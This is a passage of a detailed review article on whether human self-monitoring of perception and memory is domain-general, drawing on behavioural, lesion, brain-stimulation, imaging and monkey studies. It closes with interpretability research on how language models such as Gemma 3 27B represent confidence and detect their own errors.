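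It is harder to tell whether the model adjusts by the right amount. Mazancieux and colleagues simulated experiments with 40 trials per task, and the hierarchical model came closer to the true correlations than the separate fits did. With 400 trials, the two methods did about equally well. But the researchers set the true correlations in the simulations to those they had estimated from their own data, so the results do not show how often the model would find a correlation between unrelated abilities. In a later review, *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical estimation can inflate correlations.

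The published analysis also departed from the preregistered one. Mazancieux and colleagues had planned to measure sensitivity with AUROC, and bias as average confidence minus average accuracy. They adopted the hierarchical model after collecting the data, when Mazancieux visited Fleming's laboratory. They had good reasons to change, since AUROC varies with task skill and the four tasks differed greatly in difficulty. They also published the planned analyses in a supplement. Still, the main result needed a confirmatory study because they had not preregistered the analysis that produced it.

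### A confirmatory study and the factor analyses

*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) reports such a study, which was preregistered. It tested visual perception, memory for recently studied material, and general knowledge of nutrition and the world economy, using an adaptive procedure that adjusted the test as people answered. M-ratios correlated across domains even after Lund and colleagues controlled for cognitive ability. The tasks shared up to 15–20% of their variance, a correlation of up to about 0.4. This supports a general component, but a much weaker one than the French study's highest estimates suggest.

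Lund and colleagues were also surprised to find the lowest correlation between the two sets of knowledge questions, even though they had matched these for performance and superficial features. If self-monitoring divided neatly into domains, two tests of general knowledge should have been among the most closely related.

Correlating tasks two at a time does not show what structure produced the correlations. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers propose a structure, such as one ability behind every task, and work out what correlations it would produce. They can then compare several such structures with the data. Suppose any two perceptual tasks correlate at 0.5, as do any two cognitive tasks, but a perceptual task and a cognitive task correlate at only 0.2. One general ability cannot produce this pattern, because if it accounted for the correlations of 0.5, it would raise the others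 to about 0.5 as well. Two abilities, one for each kind of task, would produce it exactly if they correlated at 0.4, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* applied this method to ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with 253 to 547 adults. It examined more complex forms of generality than earlier studies had. The evidence favoured a weak general component plus two modules, one for perceptual tasks and one for cognitive tasks. As in the French study, hierarchical estimation gave higher correlations.

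An earlier factor analysis, *A two-process model of metacognitive monitoring* (2016), compared five models of people's monitoring judgements and found that a domain-general one fitted best. The analysis used separate factors for accuracy and error, so its result is not directly comparable with one based on M-ratio.

The two-module structure also doesn't fit well with some other findings. It implies that two knowledge tests should correlate, but in Lund and colleagues' study they correlated least. In the French study, the dots task correlated more strongly with general knowledge than the two memory tasks did with each other, although the intervals are wide enough that this ordering may be due to chance. There is good evidence that self-monitoring has some shared component, and that this component is far from the whole of it. It is much less clear how the task-specific parts divide.

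### Why overall confidence looks more general

Psychologists agree much more about metacognitive bias. Studies consistently find that people who report high confidence on one task tend to do so on others. In the French study, the correlations for average confidence ranged from 0.19 to 0.39, and each was higher than the corresponding correlation between separately fitted M-ratios.

Part of this difference comes from measurement. Average confidence weights every trial equally, whereas M-ratio depends heavily on the few wrong answers. Two equally general traits would therefore look unequal if one were measured by average confidence and the other by M-ratio. The French study's hierarchical estimates for M-ratio are mostly higher than the correlations for average confidence, but this comparison favors M-ratio because only the M-ratios were corrected for noise.

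Bias could also be general for reasons that have little to do with monitoring particular answers. Some people may prefer the upper end of a rating scale, and mood and personality can shift confidence on everything a person does. Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, tested 344 people on a dots task, then 473 others on both a dots task and a task of choosing the more populous of two countries. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident but no less accurate. People with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident despite being less accurate. Both patterns held on both tasks. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* found the same link between anxiety-depression and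 low confidence in a memory task, but the link between compulsivity and high confidence held only in part.

A general bias could also make efficiency look general when it isn't. M-ratio is supposed to be independent of bias, but Rahnev found that it rises somewhat when ratings shift towards high confidence. Suppose that M-ratio correlates at 0.3 with average confidence on each of two tasks, and that average confidence correlates at 0.4 between the tasks. Bias alone would then make the M-ratios correlate at 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.04. Even if M-ratio and confidence correlated at 0.6, the M-ratios would correlate at only 0.14. So bias could account for some of the weaker correlations, but it could explain one of 0.4 only if it affected M-ratio very strongly.

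Hu and colleagues looked for generality in how people form their confidence. Their model assumes that people combine their experience of the present item, such as how familiar a word feels, with a prior belief about how good they are at the task. The weight on experience is 1/(1 + σ²), where σ reflects how loosely a person thinks that experience is tied to performance. The weight is 0.8 when σ is 0.5, so ratings vary a lot from item to item, but it falls to 0.2 when σ is 2, which keeps ratings close to the prior belief.

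In the first experiment of one study, 68 people chose which of two rectangles had the larger blue area and took a word-recognition test, with 200 trials of each task. Across the study's experiments and six published ones, the weight on experience correlated clearly between perception and memory, while M-ratio correlated only weakly. The researchers conclude that M-ratio may underestimate how general metacognition is, because it also depends on how well the available clues predict success in each task. That may be true of how people form confidence, but the weight is designed to be independent of whether confidence matches accuracy. People could therefore share a style of rating across tasks without being equally good at spotting their errors.

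### Is the shared skill a sense of difficulty?

Mazancieux and colleagues suggested that the common component might be the ability to infer how difficult a question is. In the dots task, people can see that a large difference between the circles is easier to judge than a small one. They can also tell that a question about a famous actor is easier than one about an obscure actor, because they have a rough idea of what other people know. It is harder to tell which of 40 unrelated word pairs will be difficult to remember. This would explain why the dots task correlated most with general knowledge and least with word pairs.

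The design of the dots task makes the idea more plausible. One circle always had 50 dots and the other had between 25 and 75, so someone could give useful ratings just by noticing how large the difference was. Kadavath and colleagues had to check for the same shortcut in their P(IK) predictor.

However, the idea depends on the difference between correlations of 0.69 and 0.28, whose intervals overlap from 0.36 to 0.60. The results of Lund and colleagues also count against it. People should recognise obscure questions about economics as readily as those about nutrition, so the two knowledge tests should have correlated strongly, but they had the lowest correlation.

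Lund and colleagues think that people's prior beliefs about themselves may explain this. Someone who cooks a lot may expect to do well on nutrition and badly on economics, and these expectations may be more accurate in some subjects than in others. This would limit the sense-of-difficulty account without refuting it, because people could combine a general skill at judging how hard questions are with beliefs about what they know. A stronger test would be to give people the same two tasks twice, once with a mixture of easy and hard items and once with all items equally hard. If the shared skill is a sense of difficulty, the correlation should mostly disappear in the second version.

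### Does training carry over?

Training is a more direct test than correlation. If practice at judging one's own eyesight also improves judgements of one's own memory, the two must share something that practice can change.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, found that training people to judge their accuracy on a visual task also improved their judgments on memory tests. Their 61 participants chose the brighter of two images over eight training sessions of 270 trials each, and received points after every 27 trials. For 32 people, the points depended on the difficulty level they had reached. For the other 29, the points depended on how closely their confidence matched their accuracy, scored as one minus the squared gap between the two. Before and after training, everyone also took memory tests, which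 they had not practised. Compared with the first group, the second improved at matching confidence to accuracy, and the improvement extended to new images and to memory. The second group's M-ratios also rose.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed two problems with the design. People earned nothing for good ratings in the session before training, so part of the change might reflect the introduction of rewards. The meaning of the four-point confidence scale also changed. Before training, people would naturally use 1, "very low confidence", for a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right. During training, the scoring rule treated ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chances of being right. A guess rated 1 then earned 0.50 on average, while a guess rated 2 or 3 earned 0.72. The rule therefore rewarded people for moving up the scale from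 1, whether or not they had become better at detecting their errors.

The timing of the improvement supports this criticism. Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that confidence in the second group had jumped between the last five trials before training and the first five trials of training. M-ratio had also risen by the first training session. From then on, the group that received feedback on its confidence gained no more than the control group.

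Rouy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scoring rule in which 1 meant a 50% chance. They reused the original control group and found no improvement in M-ratio relative to it. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. They stopped recruiting after 18 people, when their first check met a preregistered stopping rule, so this is moderate evidence from a small group.

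Rouy and colleagues tried to separate the two problems but got no firm answer. People in the new study were about as confident as the trained group in the original, even though the meaning of their confidence scale did not change. This suggests that rewards mattered more than the change of scale, though Rouy and colleagues are cautious about comparing confidence levels between studies. Either way, the original transfer result is now weak evidence for a general skill. The replication also doesn't show that self-monitoring is specific to each task, because training did not improve M-ratio on the practised task, so there was no improvement that could transfer to another.

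### From differences between people to a process within one mind

These studies mostly test whether abilities vary together from person to person, which is a different question from whether one process produces them. People with a strong left hand usually have a strong right hand, though each hand has its own muscles, because health, age and exercise affect both. Two separate monitors could be related in the same way if motivation or attention affected both. Mazancieux and colleagues call this spurious generality in their review. M-ratio removes part of the problem by adjusting for task skill, but it cannot remove an influence that affects both monitors without affecting task skill.

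A low correlation can also mislead, because people could share a general monitor without their scores correlating. If the monitor worked equally well in everyone, people's M-ratios would differ only because of other things, such as how useful the available clues are to them in each task. For the same reason, a shared variance of 15% does not mean that a general process does 15% of the monitoring. Shared variance reflects differences between people, so a process that hardly differs between them contributes little to it. Shared variance also doesn't show that all of metacognition is general. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* (2025), a study of 330 people, points out that some parts may still be specific to a domain, such as people's explicit beliefs about their own abilities.

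Experiments that compare tasks within one person test more directly how people judge their own accuracy. In some, a person makes a visual decision and then an auditory one, and says which is more likely to be right. According to Mazancieux and colleagues' review, people can do this as precisely as they compare two decisions within one sense. The brain therefore seems to express confidence about sights and sounds on a common scale, though separate monitors could still share that scale. The review found no evidence of a common scale for perception and memory, and no evidence in any domain for the strongest form of generality, in which one mechanism monitors everything.

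## What brain injuries and brain imaging separate

If people use separate mechanisms to monitor perception and memory, a brain injury should sometimes impair one kind of monitoring and spare the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation.

An injury that makes people worse at judging their own perceptual decisions but not their own memories produces a single dissociation. This could mean that separate mechanisms monitor perception and memory, but one mechanism might monitor both, and perception might be harder to monitor. Similarly, someone with a bad knee may manage level ground but not stairs. A double dissociation requires another injury, elsewhere in the brain, that makes people worse at judging their memories but not their perception. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, because perception would have to be both harder and easier to monitor than memory.

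Injuries support stronger conclusions than brain scans do. A scan may show activity in a region rising with confidence, but the activity may reflect something that accompanies confidence, such as a quick decision or the expectation of a reward. If damage to a region makes people worse at something, the tissue probably contributed to it, either directly or by carrying signals between other regions. Researchers can also briefly disturb a region in healthy people with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends magnetic pulses through the skull.

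Brain injuries and brain imaging can isolate self-monitoring only when people still do the task itself equally well. In *The posterior parietal cortex and subjectively perceived confidence during memory retrieval*, transcranial magnetic stimulation of a region in the left parietal lobe raised the confidence of people with poor recognition memory. But the stimulation also improved their sense of which words were familiar, so they may have become more confident because their memory was better.

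### Damage to the front of the brain

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) tested patients at least six months after surgery for tumours or epilepsy. Seven had damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, and eleven had damage to the temporal lobe. Nineteen people without brain damage served as controls.

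Everyone did 200 trials of a dots task, and a program adjusted the difficulty for each person. They also did 200 trials of a memory task, in which they studied lists of 50 words and then picked the studied word from each pair they were shown. After every answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

| Group | Dots, % correct | Words, % correct | M-ratio, dots | M-ratio, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
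| Anterior prefrontal damage (7) | 66 | 70 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage (11) | 66 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No damage (19) | 65 | 74 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or average confidence on either task. But the prefrontal patients' confidence was less than half as informative as an ideal observer's on the dots task, and close to ideal on the memory task. Their log M-ratios on the dots task were about 1.6 standard deviations below the controls' (t-test, p = 0.001). Fleming and colleagues found that, relative to the controls, the damage affected confidence judgments about perception significantly more than those about memory (p = 0.010), and this held after they allowed for IQ, sex and the size of the injury.

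The comparison with the temporal lobe patients is weaker. On the dots task, the two groups of patients differed by about one standard deviation, which is borderline significant (p = 0.059). This comparison matters because it tests whether the location of the damage was responsible, rather than brain surgery in general.

Each patient's score is also noisy, because d' was only about 0.8 on the dots task and each task had only 200 trials, both below what Rahnev recommends for M-ratio. The injuries also extended into other parts of the prefrontal cortex and into the fibres beneath it.

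Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single dissociation. They doubt that perception was harder to monitor than memory, because both tasks required the same kind of choice and rating, and M-ratio adjusts for each person's task performance. But two tasks with the same accuracy can still differ in how hard it is to judge one's answers. The healthy controls also had a lower M-ratio on the dots task than on the memory task, as we would expect if perception were harder to monitor.

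Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018) found no impairment after similar surgery. In *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection*, they reported that patients could still judge themselves well after surgeons removed anterior prefrontal tissue from one or both sides of the brain. Science Trends' summary, *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients*, attributes this to built-in redundancy, which lets other networks take over.

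If so, the missing tissue may have played a part before surgery even though patients scored normally months later. The memory result in Fleming and colleagues' study has the same problem, because the patients might have lost both abilities at first and then recovered only one. Recovery cannot explain why their judgements of perception were still impaired, but Lemaitre and colleagues' result casts doubt on whether such damage generally causes this impairment.

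### The precuneus and memory

The best candidate for the other half of a double dissociation is the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe towards the back of the head. McCurdy and colleagues found that people's M-ratios for perception and memory correlated, and also scanned the participants' brains. People with more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex tended to have higher M-ratios for perception, and people with more in the precuneus tended to have higher ones for memory. The sizes of the two regions were also correlated. In the statistical model that fitted best, this link explained why people who were good at judging their perception were also good at judging their memory. Two separate mechanisms could therefore look like one general skill.

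Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) provides causal evidence. In a 2018 experiment, Ye and colleagues found that TMS of the precuneus made people worse at judging their memories, even after accounting for how well they remembered, but not at judging their perception. *Individual susceptibility to TMS affirms the precuneal role in meta-memory upon recollection*, by Ye, Zou and colleagues, examined why some people were more affected than others. It compared 20 minutes of stimulation over the precuneus with stimulation over the top of the head in the same people. Susceptibility was related to grey matter and to the connection between the precuneus and the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories. Ye and colleagues aimed to explain the original effect, so the second study is not an independent replication.

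Together, the prefrontal patients and the precuneus experiments form a double dissociation, but they come from separate studies that used different tasks and different measures of efficiency. The prefrontal evidence comes from seven patients with permanent injuries, and the precuneus evidence comes from healthy people under temporary stimulation.

Studies that stimulated the prefrontal cortex of healthy people have not settled the other half. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues reported that transcranial magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, made people worse at judging their visual decisions without changing their accuracy. *Response to Ruby et al* is by a group that tried to repeat this and found no reliable effect, though members of the original team disputed their methods. In 2016, Rahnev and colleagues stimulated a site further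 forward, and people's self-monitoring improved.

### Shapes and words in a scanner

Fleming and colleagues' patients judged dots in the perception task and words in the memory task, so the tasks also differed in whether they used pictures or language. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, separated the type of task from the type of material by using both abstract shapes and words in each task. In the perception task, people chose the brighter of two shapes or two words. In the memory task, they studied nine shapes or nine words and then picked the studied item from each pair.

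The researchers scanned people with functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In half the blocks, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and in the other half they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted. This control let the researchers separate activity due to judging oneself from activity due to reading a scale and pressing a button.

Average accuracy among the 24 people analysed was similar for perception (77%) and memory (78%), but it differed more within each type of item. With shapes, people were more accurate at perception than at memory (73% against 67%), while with words they were more accurate at memory (89% against 81%). They also took about twice as long to decide in the memory task. Their M-ratio was above 1 for memory and below 1 for perception, for both shapes and words. This again suggests that perception is harder to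 monitor, even at the same average accuracy.

M-ratios on the two tasks did not correlate, but the hierarchical estimate of the correlation was 0.21, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.83. The brain data are more informative than this behavioural result, which rules out little besides a strong negative correlation.

Morales and colleagues focused on four regions that earlier studies had linked to metacognition: the precuneus, the left and right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (near the outer front of the brain), and a medial frontal region (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) that includes the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The medial frontal region became less active as confidence rose in both the perception and memory tasks, while the precuneus became more active. None of the four regions differed significantly between perception and memory in how its average activity changed with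 confidence.

A brain region can have the same average response to confidence in two tasks even if it represents confidence differently in each. Suppose a region consists of two voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. High confidence raises activity by 2 units in only the first voxel during perception and only the second during memory. The average rise is 1 unit in both tasks, so comparing averages would miss the difference.

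To look for such differences, Morales and colleagues trained decoders on brain activity, much as researchers train probes on a model's hidden states. They trained each decoder to tell high from low confidence in one task, then tested it on new scans from the same task or on scans from the other task. In the two-voxel example, a decoder trained on perception would rely on the voxel that responds during perception and do no better than chance on memory. The table shows where the decoders beat chance. Because there were four regions, a result needed a p below 0.0125 to count as significant.

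| Region | Tested on the same task | Tested on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal | Not significant (p = 0.025) | Above chance (p = 0.010) |
| Precuneus | Not significant (p = 0.17) | Above chance (p = 0.0001) |
| Right rostrolateral prefrontal | Above chance (p = 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.34) |
| Left rostrolateral prefrontal | Not significant (p = 0.32) | Not significant (p = 0.19) |

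The brain seems to represent confidence in the same way across tasks in the medial frontal region and the precuneus, but differently for each task in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex. In that last region, a decoder trained and tested on the same task was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The table also shows that a failure to decode proves little. If a code in the precuneus carries over from perception to memory, it should also be readable within each task, but that test failed. One likely reason is that the single-task decoders learned from only four brain patterns per person, while the cross-task decoders learned from six. This can't explain the result in the right prefrontal region, where the cross-task decoder failed despite having more data. However, the difference between that region's within-task and cross-task results (p = 0.028) would not pass the stricter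 threshold that the researchers used for the individual tests.

Morales and colleagues also tested whether the confidence patterns predicted correct answers. They trained decoders to tell high confidence from low, then used them to separate correct answers from errors in the blocks without ratings. They also ran the test in the opposite direction. This worked in the medial frontal and right prefrontal regions. In the precuneus, which had the clearest common code for confidence, the code carried no detectable information about correctness.

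Since 2018, experiments have begun to disturb regions near the medial frontal one. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* (2025), a weak electric current over the upper midline of the frontal lobes lowered people's confidence in perceptual decisions without changing their accuracy. This suggests that the region plays a role in overall confidence, the aspect of metacognition on which people are most consistent across tasks. That experiment did not test memory, while *Common and distinct contributions of the dorsomedial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortices* (2026) tested only memory, using items that its 98 participants linked to themselves, someone close to them or a celebrity. Stimulation did not affect M-ratio differently across these three kinds of item. Neither experiment shows whether disturbing a common confidence code would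 impair judgements about both perception and memory.

### Monkeys that wager their time

Monkeys cannot rate their confidence on a scale, so in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) measured how long four monkeys would wait for a reward. In the perception task, the monkey chose between two pictures that differed in resolution. In the memory task, it watched a four-second video and chose which of two frames had come earlier. In both tasks, it then had to keep its hand on the chosen picture for an unpredictable time to earn the reward, and it could give up at any point. A monkey that waits longer is presumably more confident, and the monkeys did wait longer when they were right.

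Over 20 days of each task, the monkeys' daily accuracy correlated between perception and memory (0.27), but their daily M-ratios did not (0.11). Cai and colleagues concluded that metacognition in monkeys is highly domain-specific, but the evidence is weak. The 80 pairs of scores come from only four animals, and even if we treat every pair as independent, the 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap widely (0.05 to 0.46 and −0.11 to 0.32). The researchers also found that each monkey's M-ratios differed more between tasks than expected by chance. But this could happen just because one task was harder to monitor, and when they accounted for the direction of the difference, the result was significant in only two of the four monkeys.

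The stimulation results are stronger. In two of the monkeys, a single TMS pulse to part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, delivered 0.1 seconds after the pictures appeared, lowered M-ratio for perception without affecting accuracy. A pulse 0.1 seconds after the choice had no such effect, so in these monkeys the region contributed to confidence while the decision was still forming.

An overlapping region also seems to matter for monitoring memory. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, compared three monkeys with lesions there to three with lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and to monkeys with no lesions. All remembered the position of a cross about equally well. Only the monkeys with dorsolateral lesions had lower metacognitive scores, in a version of the task where the two possible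 positions could be close together. The monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions had trouble updating the value of rules in a sorting task. This double dissociation separates monitoring from rule updating, but it doesn't show whether one kind of monitoring is separate from another.

Partly because of such results, Cai and colleagues suggest that the dorsolateral region has a general role, even though they consider metacognition as a whole domain-specific. They did not stimulate this region during their own memory task, so the suggestion depends on imaging and on Kwok and colleagues' lesion study. But Kwok and colleagues did not use wagers or ratings, and counted fast responses as confident ones. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, undisturbed monkeys' response times were unrelated to how long they were willing to wait, which casts doubt on using speed to measure confidence. The lesions may have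 weakened the link between speed and accuracy without changing the monkeys' confidence. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, says only that metacognition in monkeys "might be domain-specific".

### Separate evaluators or separate evidence

Even a perfect double dissociation would not show whether the brain has one evaluator or several. Suppose a single evaluator receives information about the sharpness of an image from one region and about the familiarity of a word from another. Damage to the first region would impair people's judgements of their own perception, and damage to the second would impair their judgements of their own memory. If their choices relied on other information, those choices would stay as accurate as before, and the results would look the same as if the brain had two separate evaluators.

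An experiment on premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, shows that this is a realistic possibility. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, people made a visual decision and rated their confidence, and TMS disturbed the premotor signals for the response they had not chosen. This lowered their M-ratio. Few people would say that the brain evaluates its visual decisions in premotor cortex, so this region more probably supplies one of the clues for that evaluation, such as how strongly the other response competed. The anterior prefrontal cortex might likewise supply clues that matter for perception, and the precuneus might supply clues that matter for memory.

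A common code is also ambiguous, because some of the general signals that Morales and colleagues found were in regions that respond to reward, and their design could not separate being confident from expecting the benefits of being right. A decoder can also show only that information is present, not that the brain uses it. Confidence had a similar code in the precuneus in both tasks, yet stimulating that region impaired only judgements of memory. Perhaps the brain does not use the precuneus's signal when it judges perception, or gets the same information elsewhere.

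The division between perception and memory may be too coarse. In *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, TMS of the lateral prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their decisions about which way a face was turned, but not about which emotion it showed, although both are perceptual decisions about the same faces. Memory also seems to divide further. Kwok and colleagues describe drug experiments on monkeys in which different prefrontal areas supported monitoring older memories, monitoring recent ones and being aware of never having seen something. The regions are also not confined to their supposed domains. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, the fine structure of the hippocampus is related to how well people judge themselves even on perceptual tasks.

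The best-supported conclusion is that self-monitoring can get worse while task performance stays the same. Lesions and brain stimulation have both produced this result, in monkeys as well as people. Monitoring perception and monitoring memory probably depend on partly different brain tissue, though this is less certain. Imaging makes it plausible that the brain has both general and task-specific confidence signals, but most of that evidence comes from one study of 24 people.

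A more decisive experiment would disturb only the common code while the same people did both tasks, and test whether both kinds of judgement got worse. TMS is too imprecise for this because it disturbs everything a patch of cortex does. In a language model, researchers can erase a single direction from the hidden states.

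## Where a model's signal of its own errors comes from

Researchers can look for the source of an error signal more directly in a language model than in a brain, because they can record and change any of the model's hidden states.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney". Its token probabilities might indicate the error, for example if "Sydney" had a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" had most of the rest. If the model instead wrote "Sydney" with near certainty, a later evaluation of the finished answer might still show that it fits the question badly. Or the model might estimate that questions like this one are hard, regardless of which answer it gives.

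These three sources lead to different predictions about generality. A model computes token probabilities for everything it writes, so a signal based on them would exist in every task, but it would be useful only where the probabilities track correctness, and it would miss confident errors. A later evaluation could be general if one routine compares any answer with any question. It could also be a collection of separate checks, because checking the name of a capital city takes factual knowledge and checking a sum takes arithmetic. An estimate of difficulty, which Mazancieux and colleagues suggested as the shared component in people, should carry over between models more easily than between tasks. Most models do worse on questions about obscure people than famous ones, and on long sums than short ones, but a hard trivia question and a hard sum share few outward signs of difficulty.

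### First-order and second-order confidence

Confidence is first-order if it comes from the same process that produced the answer, and second-order if it comes from a partly separate evaluation of that answer. The ideal observer in the dots task has first-order confidence, because the same evidence determines both its choice and its confidence. It can be unsure, but it can never conclude that the other circle was better, because it would then have chosen that one. People who notice a mistake just after pressing a key have second-order confidence.

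The first-order measure in a language model is the probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that a model with only this measure could not detect its errors. Their models always wrote the most probable next token, so the probabilities favoured whatever answer the model gave. The argument is slightly too strong for open questions, where the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.2 and is then probably wrong. But token probabilities would still give the model little reason to prefer a different answer.

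Many of the same researchers had already looked for second-order confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the answer it had written, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. The line break is a token with its own hidden states, which can reflect the question and the answer but not the request, because the model processes text from left to right.

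Adding a "high confidence" direction to the hidden state at the line break raised the rating Gemma then gave, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. Copying the line break's state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one also lowered the rating. Interventions at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first token, had no effect.

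These results suggest that Gemma evaluates an answer as soon as it is complete and uses that evaluation later when someone asks for a rating. Such a second-order signal can contain different information from the token probabilities without being more accurate. Six measures based on token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. But the ratings (AUROC 0.71) were no better than token probabilities (0.75) at separating right answers from wrong ones.

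### Gemma checks its own answers

In their April 2026 study, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the signal at the line break also helps a model to catch and correct its errors. The experiment had three steps:

1. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. It saw each question again with its own answer and replied Y or N to say whether the answer was correct.
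3. It saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and gave what it now believed was the correct answer.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. About a third of these changes produced a right answer.

Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did no better than about chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The confidence ratings from the first step reached about 0.7. If confidence and error detection both came from the token probabilities, the probabilities should have predicted rejection at least as well as the ratings did.

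The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden state at layer 30 of 62, taken at the line break after the answer. They compared each probe with the best combination of other measures, which included token probabilities and the confidence rating. When the task was to predict the verdict on all answers, the combination also included whether the answer was actually right.

| What the probe predicts | Number of answers | AUROC of other measures | AUROC of probe |
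|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.986 figure measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's own verdict, not whether the answer was right. A probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would still miss the 68% of errors that Gemma judged correct. Used as an error detector, the yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of 0.65, calculated from the percentages above, while token probabilities reached 0.76 on the same answers. A graded score could do better than a yes or no, but the probe's score still correlated much more strongly with how firmly Gemma favoured Y over N (0.91) than with whether the answer was right (0.46). The probe's success is mainly evidence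 that the verdict has largely formed before Gemma processes the request for one.

The last row does concern whether an answer is true, but the answer is the model's second one. The probe's AUROC of 0.614 is modest, but nothing else Kumaran and colleagues measured beat chance. They conclude that the hidden state reflects whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The result also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe reached 0.679 and the other measures reached 0.575.

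### Does the model use what the probe reads?

For 1,000 questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input vectors of each answer's tokens in Gemma with averages from other questions. This removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging, and the d' of its verdicts fell from 1.17 to 0.09.

Next, they restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time, a technique called activation patching. Restoring it at the line break in layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, recovering about 74% of what Gemma had lost. Restoring it at the token after the line break had no effect, even though a probe could decode the verdict there too.

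They also ran the opposite test, leaving the answer intact and replacing the line break's hidden state with an average. This had no effect, but replacing the hidden state of the answer's last token in the same way abolished error detection at some layers. At layer 27, replacing that state alone left a d' of 0.82, and replacing both left 0.31. The line break therefore holds enough information to restore most of Gemma's error detection, but Gemma can detect errors without it because the answer's last token holds much of the same information.

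Patching restores the whole hidden state, which in Gemma is 5,376 numbers, so it might restore only the identity of the answer and leave later layers to evaluate it. The swaps in the earlier study are evidence against this. If the line break carried only the answer's identity, a hidden state from another question should have disrupted Gemma's confidence in the same way whether it came from a high-confidence or a low-confidence answer. Instead, confidence moved towards the level of the answer that supplied the state. However, that test measured confidence ratings, not verdicts.

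### How much of the signal is difficulty?

An estimate of a question's difficulty cannot alone explain Gemma's judgments, because they varied with the answer when the question stayed the same. Kumaran and colleagues also had the model judge incorrect answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. It accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions.

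But the difficulty of the question can still contribute to the signal. When the researchers hid the answer from Qwen 2.5 7B, as they had with Gemma, Qwen's d' fell only from 1.44 to 0.83. More than half of its sensitivity to errors remained, probably because it still had the question and could estimate how hard it was. Two models can therefore use a different mix of sources for the same task.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the direction that predicts Gemma's verdict with one that predicts P(IK), which they estimated by sampling 20 answers to each question. The cosine between the two was 0.007, and they concluded that the error signal is not a proxy for difficulty. The low cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because probes with perpendicular directions can still give related scores. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, two probes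 that each read a different one have perpendicular directions and identical scores. A regression gives better support. Adding the probe's score to P(IK), token probabilities, the confidence rating and the verdict raised the AUROC for predicting whether Gemma would change its answer from 0.919 to 0.958.

Probes that read only the question are more prone to this problem. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes how a probe might learn that a model usually fails on questions about people's field of work. Because the probe would have learned to recognise a type of question, it would flag such a question about Abraham Lincoln even if the model knew the answer.

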